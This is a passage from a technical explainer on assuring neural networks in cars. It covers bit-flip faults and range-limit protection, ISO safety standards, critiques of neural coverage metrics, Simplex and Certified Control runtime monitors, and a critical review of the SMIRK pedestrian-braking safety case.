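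If a command must stay below 2.5, a counterexample still earns full points when the reference program computes 2.49995 for it, which is just within the limit. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise, since the reference program also rounds. A carmaker can at least run a doubtful input on the car's own computer to see how that computer handles it.

### One flipped bit

Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in a computer's memory. The effect depends on which bit it is. A 32-bit number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value. For a weight of 0.5, single flips have these effects:

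| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 · 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 · 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all trained weights. Flipping it multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and in the format above the worst flip changes a weight by 8, so quantisation also limits the damage from hardware faults.

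Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped one random bit per image in three image classifiers. They altered either a weight or an intermediate value, meaning a number that a layer passes on. The table shows how often this made a correct answer wrong, and what share of these errors came from the highest exponent bit:

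| Network | Weight: errors | From the highest exponent bit | Intermediate value: errors | From the highest exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% | 1.6% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 24.5% |

Only one bit flip in 32 hits the highest exponent bit. The error rates for weights therefore imply that flipping this bit changes the answer in roughly 57 to 77 per cent of cases, while flipping any of the other 31 bits almost never does.

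Bit flips affect intermediate values differently because many of these values are larger than 2. In the number 3, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it reduces the number almost to zero, while flipping the next bit raises it to about 5.5 · 10¹⁹. *TreeFI* (2026) also finds, in tests on a small convolutional network, that the effect of flipping a given bit depends strongly on the original value.

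Lami and colleagues wrote in 2017 that local faults in hidden layers degrade a network's performance rather than cause a system failure. That is true of about 98 in 100 random flips in these classifiers, but a single flip of the wrong bit can disable a network. Take the one-unit brake controller from the section on controllers:

braking = ReLU(0.2c − 0.1d + 0.5)

If the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.1 flips, the weight becomes about 3.4 · 10³⁷. The sum is then hugely negative at any ordinary distance d, so the braking command is zero and the car never brakes. Checking the output doesn't reveal the fault, because zero is a normal braking command.

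Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested in a simulator how bit flips affect driving. They flipped two bits at a time in the weights of an older openpilot network, because common error-correcting memory repairs single flips. When they searched for the two most harmful bits and flipped them at a vulnerable moment, 24.5 per cent of 400 runs ended in a forward collision and 61 per cent in a side collision.

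Flipping two randomly chosen sign bits caused no collisions. The search could also choose exponent bits, so the comparison may make random faults look less harmful than they are. The search shows that dangerous pairs of bits exist, but not how often radiation would hit one. A newer openpilot network uses 16-bit numbers, in which flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small weight by only 65,536. Selected flips still caused forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of runs.

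These rates may not apply to other networks. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, found that fault tolerance varies by orders of magnitude with the model, the type of layer and its structure.

### Stopping an error between layers

Some layers happen to stop certain errors. ReLU turns a large negative value into zero. Max pooling drops a value that has become too small if a correct value in the same window is larger. For example, if a window contains 3, 1, 2 and 0, max pooling outputs 3 even if an error changes the 1 to 0. But if the error changes the 1 to 10³⁸, max pooling outputs 10³⁸, and average pooling outputs about a quarter of that.

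Range limits catch the huge values that bit flips can produce. Developers run the network on many training images and record the largest value in each layer as its limit. In the car, the program checks every value against the limit for its layer. Geissler and colleagues found that this check detected nearly all the bit flips that led to a wrong answer. It raised no alarms on their fault-free test images, though road scenes very unlike the training images might exceed the limits without any fault.

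The program can replace an excessive value with the limit or with zero. Zero worked better for faulty weights, probably because the network still treats a value at the limit as a very strong feature. A convolutional layer applies a faulty weight at every position, so one bit flip can produce a grid of these false features. With ten faulty weights per image, at least half of the answers were wrong without protection, but only about 1 per cent or less were wrong when the program set excessive values to zero.

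Geissler and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on traffic camera images. The most common dangerous error from faulty weights was classifying a pedestrian as a car. Setting excessive values to zero prevented over 99 per cent of these misclassifications.

### Errors that stay in memory

In any kind of network, a bit flip in a weight affects every frame until the computer reloads that weight. A bit flip in an intermediate value affects only one frame if the network has no recurrence, because the network recomputes the value for the next frame. In a recurrent network, the same fault can enter the hidden state and remain there.

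Suppose the recurrent unit from the section on proofs, hₜ = ReLU(0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), has a hidden state of 0.5 when the highest exponent bit flips. The error shrinks by a tenth per step, so it takes 858 steps to fall below 0.1, or 43 seconds at 20 steps a second. But with inputs between −1 and 1, the hidden state can't exceed 10 without a fault, as proved earlier. If the program caps it at 10, the error falls below 0.1 within 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds. Fault-free operation can't exceed a range limit derived from an invariant, but it can exceed one taken from training images.

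A corrupted cell state in an LSTM is harder to notice because the hidden state still lies between −1 and 1 even if a cell entry is 10³⁸. The program therefore has to check the cell state itself. *Zero-memory-overhead clipping-based fault tolerance for LSTM deep neural networks* (Parchekani, Nazari and colleagues, 2024) proposes range limits that need no extra memory.

Some faults produce a value called "not a number", which normally turns every sum or product that includes it into "not a number" as well. A single-frame network can recover with the next image, but a recurrent network may need its hidden state reset.

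Fewer measurements exist for recurrent networks than for image classifiers, and they come from applications other than cars. *RNNFast* (2018) simulated errors in a new type of memory for a recurrent translation network. At an error probability of 4.5 · 10⁻⁷, the translations were virtually unaffected, but at higher rates they became much worse unless the chip corrected or reduced the errors. With this protection, accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent at an error probability of 10⁻³. Vasquez, LeCompte and colleagues (2024) injected faults into the weights and biases of four LSTMs and proposed error-correcting codes for selected ones. Neither experiment shows how long one corrupted hidden value would affect a car's steering or braking.

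Weights are easier to protect than a hidden state because they stay fixed after development. The computer can regularly check them against a stored checksum and reload them if they don't match. A hidden state changes at every step, so there is no reference copy unless the car runs the network twice. Range limits miss any error that leaves the state within its normal range.

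## Test coverage and the safety case

An assessor needs a safety case that links proofs, road tests and fault checks to the claim that a function is acceptably safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three documents that shape safety cases for cars, but they leave each manufacturer to argue that its evidence is sufficient. Researchers have proposed several measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a neural network, but these measures are weaker evidence than their names suggest.

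### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a programming error or a flipped bit that disables the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. As *Safely Entering the Deep* explains, these ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. According to Zhang and Li, the standard also requires a safety case.

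The current edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, dates from 2018. In mid-2026, the next edition of Part 6, which covers software, was a draft open to comments from ISO's members, and Part 7, on production and operation, was still a working draft. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the new edition in 2027, with the software part adapted to machine learning.

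ISO 21448 covers functions that are dangerous even though nothing has broken down. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes may be working as trained. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the standard's process as a loop in which engineers test the scenarios they know to be dangerous, search for unknown ones, and change the function until the remaining risk is acceptable. The process covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, such as the altered road signs described earlier.

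ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to components that use AI. It covers safety requirements, data sets, testing, safety analysis and checks during operation. AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so a carmaker has to work out how the evidence for a recurrent network should differ from that for a convolutional one. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

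Which documents apply depends on the function. ISO 21448 covers functions whose safety depends on correctly interpreting the surroundings from sensor data. It does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 still applies to that controller.

These standards are not laws. A carmaker also needs type approval, the legal permission to sell a type of vehicle. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, for example, require a documented safety concept, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and tests of the vehicle.

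### One image runs every line

One test input runs every line of a network's code, as the first section showed. Branch coverage, a stricter measure, counts the outcomes of each decision in the code that the tests have produced. If a conventional braking program contains the line "if the gap is under 10 metres", the tests must include at least one gap below 10 metres and one above. If no test has produced one of these outcomes, the program's behaviour in that case is unchecked.

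The only decision in a ReLU network's code may be whether a sum is greater than zero. Given the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden units of the three-unit network from the first section compute the sums 1 and 0. This single test case produces both outcomes of the decision, so branch coverage is 100 per cent. A camera image produces many thousands of sums, almost certainly some positive and some negative. A single photograph of an empty car park can therefore give full branch coverage of a pedestrian detector without testing whether it detects pedestrians.

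### Counting units instead of lines

In 2017 Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Their tool, DeepXplore, alters an image until several networks trained for the same task give different outputs. It also searches for changes that activate units no earlier test has activated. This method can find errors without a specification of the correct output, because if one network steers left and another steers right, at least one is wrong. But it can't find an error that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data probably share many.

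Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied neuron coverage to steering networks in 2018. Their tool, DeepTest, alters road photographs by adding fog or rain, changing the brightness, or shifting and rotating them. It then checks that the steering command stays about the same, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct command. However, a rotated picture may require slightly different steering, so the tester has to choose a tolerance.

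The networks DeepTest tested included convolutional networks and one that combined convolutional layers with an LSTM. Coverage tools like DeepTest usually count each convolutional filter as one unit and average its output over the image. The first layer of VGG-16 then has 64 units to cover instead of 3.2 million. This is practical, but a filter can count as covered because it responded to the sky, even if no test checked its response to the road ahead. For the LSTM, DeepTest unrolled the network and counted each unit separately at every time step.

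The three-unit network shows that tests with full neuron coverage can miss a fault. The input (1, 0) activates the first hidden unit and the output unit, and (1, 1) activates both hidden units, so these two tests give 100 per cent coverage. They don't refute the false claim that equal inputs always give an output of 0, because the network violates it at (0.5, 0.5) but not at (1, 1).

Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening proposed stricter criteria in 2018. They adapted a rule for safety-critical programs under which tests must show that each condition can change a decision on its own. In one version for networks, the tester looks at a unit in one layer and a unit in the next. She needs two tests between which the earlier unit switches on or off, the rest of its layer doesn't switch, and the later unit switches too. Three tests are enough for the small network:

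| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | off | off |
| 1, 0 | on | off | on |
| 1, 1 | on | on | off |

The tests again achieve complete coverage without exposing the false claim. The criterion is also impractical for image networks, because the first two layers of VGG-16 alone have about 1.8 billion connected pairs of units, and almost any change to a photograph switches many units at once.

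A useful coverage measure for recurrent networks has to include how the hidden state changes over time. DeepStellar, which Xiaoning Du and colleagues published in 2019, reduces the hidden state to a few numbers and divides the range of each into intervals. For example, three numbers with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells. The tool records how the hidden state moves between cells as the network processes training sequences, then measures how many of these moves the tests repeat.

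For the misfire warning light described earlier, a test sequence of eleven firings can cover all eight possible moves and still miss a memory that fades slowly and lets the light go off much later. Smaller cells might show the fading as a series of new moves, but only if a test runs long enough. Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on speech recognition and image classification, so its value for driving functions is unknown.

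### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took attacks that alter images to cause wrong answers and added a reward for activating more units. Tests with higher coverage found fewer faults, had less natural images, and produced wrong answers more concentrated on particular classes. One likely reason is that a strange pattern can activate many units without resembling anything a camera would record.

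Their result is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is less informative about using coverage to compare two collections of real road images, because they studied artificially altered images.

In 2022, Zhou Yang and colleagues repeated a different critical study with a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that coverage-guided searches were less effective than direct attacks at finding faults. But retraining a network on images from the direct attacks did not repair the faults that the coverage-guided searches had found, so the two methods seem to find partly different faults.

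Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang responded to such criticism with a new measure. It measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together, instead of counting units one by one. They reported that it reflected the diversity of a test set better than earlier measures and helped a search find more errors. This suggests that neuron coverage is weak partly because of how it counts units, though diverse tests can still miss a dangerous case.

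Low coverage can be a useful warning. If a large test set leaves half of a detector's units inactive, the test set may lack whole types of scenes. High coverage provides little assurance that the network is safe, so a safety case should not use it as evidence.

### A simple controller that can take over

Driving alone can't easily provide enough evidence either. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Every software change undermines the result, because the miles came from an earlier version. A safety case can reduce this burden by relying on the structure of the system, for example on a runtime monitor that prevents the worst consequences of an error.

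In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller does the normal driving and a simpler, carefully checked controller serves as a backup. Engineers first define the safe states, then identify a recovery region within them from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over before the vehicle leaves this region. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, in which a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

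The braking rule from the section on controllers is such a monitor for a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The neural controller controls the car while the gap is large enough to wait for its next command, and otherwise the simple controller brakes. An engineer can check this rule without analysing the network, however large it is.

The rule still depends on a correct measurement of the gap. If the perception software, which turns sensor data into distances, greatly overestimates the gap, the monitor doesn't intervene. In a standard Simplex design, this software is outside the monitor, and safety depends entirely on it.

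### Why perception is harder to back up than control

A short program can check a controller's commands against a formula, but there is no such formula for finding a pedestrian in an image. A second neural network could check the main one, but it would be just as hard to verify and might make the same mistakes. A much simpler detector would be easier to verify but would raise too many false alarms or miss too many obstacles.

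According to Jackson and colleagues, designing a monitor is difficult because it should be small enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, and these requirements conflict. Falling snow is an example. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects each beam, including snowflakes. A monitor that brakes when at least 10 per cent of the measured points are close to the car would miss a motorcycle that covers only 5 per cent of them, but dense snow could trigger it on an empty road. Changing the threshold reduces one of these errors and makes the other worse. Filtering out the snow first would help, but the filter would also need verifying.

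Existing systems meet only some of the requirements. Jackson and colleagues note that radar-based automatic emergency braking can be simple but may brake too late to prevent a collision. Monitors that use the car's full perception system can react earlier and more selectively, but they depend on the networks they are supposed to check.

### Evidence that a small program can check

Certified Control gives the difficult work to the main system and leaves only a check to the monitor. The main system has to supply a certificate, which contains the proposed action and the sensor data that justify it. With a laser scanner, this works as follows:

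1. The main system removes the points it considers snow, using any method it likes.
2. It sends the remaining points to the monitor. The scanner signs each point, so the main system can leave points out but can't invent them.
3. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
4. It also checks that the points cover the cross-section of the lane, with no gap wider or taller than a fixed limit.
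5. If either check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

If the limit is 20 centimetres in both directions, an obstacle wider and taller than that must block at least one of the beams in the certificate. If the main system includes the resulting point, the distance check fails. If it instead misclassifies the obstacle as snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap and the coverage check fails. The monitor doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, so the missing specification is not a problem here.

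Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When the road was free of obstacles, the monitor accepted the certificate despite the confetti. When they changed the main system so that it wrongly removed the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code and the main system has 2,162. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. The car did not yet sign the scanner's points, but in a separate test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

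The guarantee does not cover a tall, thin pole or a sloping branch that fits between the points. The car stops for a paper bag just as it would for a rock of the same size. The certificate describes only the present moment, so it doesn't exclude a pedestrian stepping into the lane a second later. On an open road, beams that hit nothing within range return no points, which would leave gaps in a certificate for an empty lane. A usable version needs a way to treat these missing points as evidence of free space.

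Lane markings are harder to check because they are painted signs, not physical obstacles. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that matching bright lines or edges appear in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, which openpilot itself corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when the markings were badly faded or covered by other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car.

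Sunlight on a concrete barrier can pass all of these checks as a lane marking. Jackson and colleagues therefore added laser points to show that the lines lie on the ground. The monitor rejected a line raised on a platform in a test, but it relied on the main system's calculation of where the ground was.

The approach suits systems that can output the sensor evidence for each action. An end-to-end network that outputs only a steering command doesn't provide this evidence, so a developer would need to add a separate component to find it.

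### A published safety case: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, in a simulator. They published the software, data and complete safety case, and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. A radar reports objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A convolutional detector, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor, which they call a safety cage, rejects images that look too different from the training data. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the image, the car brakes as hard as it can.

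The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake for no reason, and the driver could do almost nothing about it. The team therefore set limits for both kinds of error and added requirements for speed and for how accurately SMIRK located pedestrians.

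All the images came from the simulator. The team trained the detector on three human figures and a cylinder, used other figures and shapes for internal tests, and kept a woman in business clothes, a child, a road worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final check. Engineers who had not worked on the detector carried out this check. The table shows the results with and without the part of the monitor that detects unfamiliar images:

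| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

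The first row counts all images, including those without a pedestrian, so it makes the detector look worse than it was. The last row is more worrying because the test report recorded a pass for the system with the monitor, which failed the written requirement. That requirement allows at most 1 per cent of sequences to have more than one miss, but the report used a limit of 3 per cent.

The monitor caused this failure. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. The published results show that 2,546 of these were of the road worker. The monitor was trained on three people in ordinary clothes, and the road worker apparently looked too different from them. SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single wrong rejection can prevent it from braking for that person later. It still braked in all four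 system tests that used the road worker and fixed settings.

The system tests covered 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, and the team repeated them with small random changes. In the 25 fixed scenarios, SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a shape in 26 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, this result would rule out only false alarm rates above about 11 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

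The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of six conditions, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, aiming to include every pair of values from different conditions at least once. Twenty-five scenarios are too few for this, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. This is also a form of coverage, but it measures driving situations instead of the network, so a gap is a pair of values that wasn't tested. Only one scenario had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision.

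In that scenario the pedestrian started 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before the impact. They were approaching each other at about 19 m/s, so the car had roughly a second to brake. Even moderate braking of 4 m/s² in that time should have reduced its speed by more than 4 m/s. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar's first warning and the braking, but this would not show whether the warning itself came late. A safety case for a real car would have to explain why it barely slowed.

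Other gaps come from the simulator. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes hardly changed, and only the shapes the team added could be mistaken for a pedestrian. The car stood still while the camera recorded the training images. The final check used 208,884 images from only 1,888 short scenes.

SMIRK is still a useful example because it is open enough for outsiders to find such problems. It also shows why a safety case needs evidence that the complete system meets each requirement. The detector met the limit on repeated misses by itself but failed it when combined with a safety mechanism.

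### A different network in the same safety case

Suppose a small fully connected network used the gap and the closing speed to calculate how hard SMIRK brakes. Its main requirement would be a formula, and a verifier could prove that the network meets it for every gap and speed in the domain, so the team would not need thousands of scenes to support that claim. A simple range check could replace the detector for unfamiliar images, and the braking rule described above could serve as a monitor. The safety case would still need evidence for the assumptions behind the proof, especially the available grip, the measurement errors and the rounding in the car's computer. A closed-loop proof could show that the car stops in time, but only if perception supplies the right gap.

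A recurrent network that predicts where a pedestrian will walk would need different data, because every pedestrian in SMIRK's training scenes moves in a straight line at constant speed. A predictor could score perfectly on such scenes by extending the line, then fail when a real pedestrian stops at the kerb. The team would have to record people who hesitate, turn or start to run, and write requirements that cover whole sequences, as SMIRK's limit on repeated misses already does. They would also have to test the predictor after a restart, after a gap in the camera data and after a long run.

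A monitor for the predictor could compare each prediction with what the pedestrian did, but it would find an error only afterwards. A more cautious monitor could assume that she may move in any direction at the domain's top speed of 15 km/h. After two seconds she could be anywhere within 8.3 metres, so a car that avoided this area would brake for many people who never leave the pavement. A certificate can't solve this problem, because no sensor reading shows where a person will go next.
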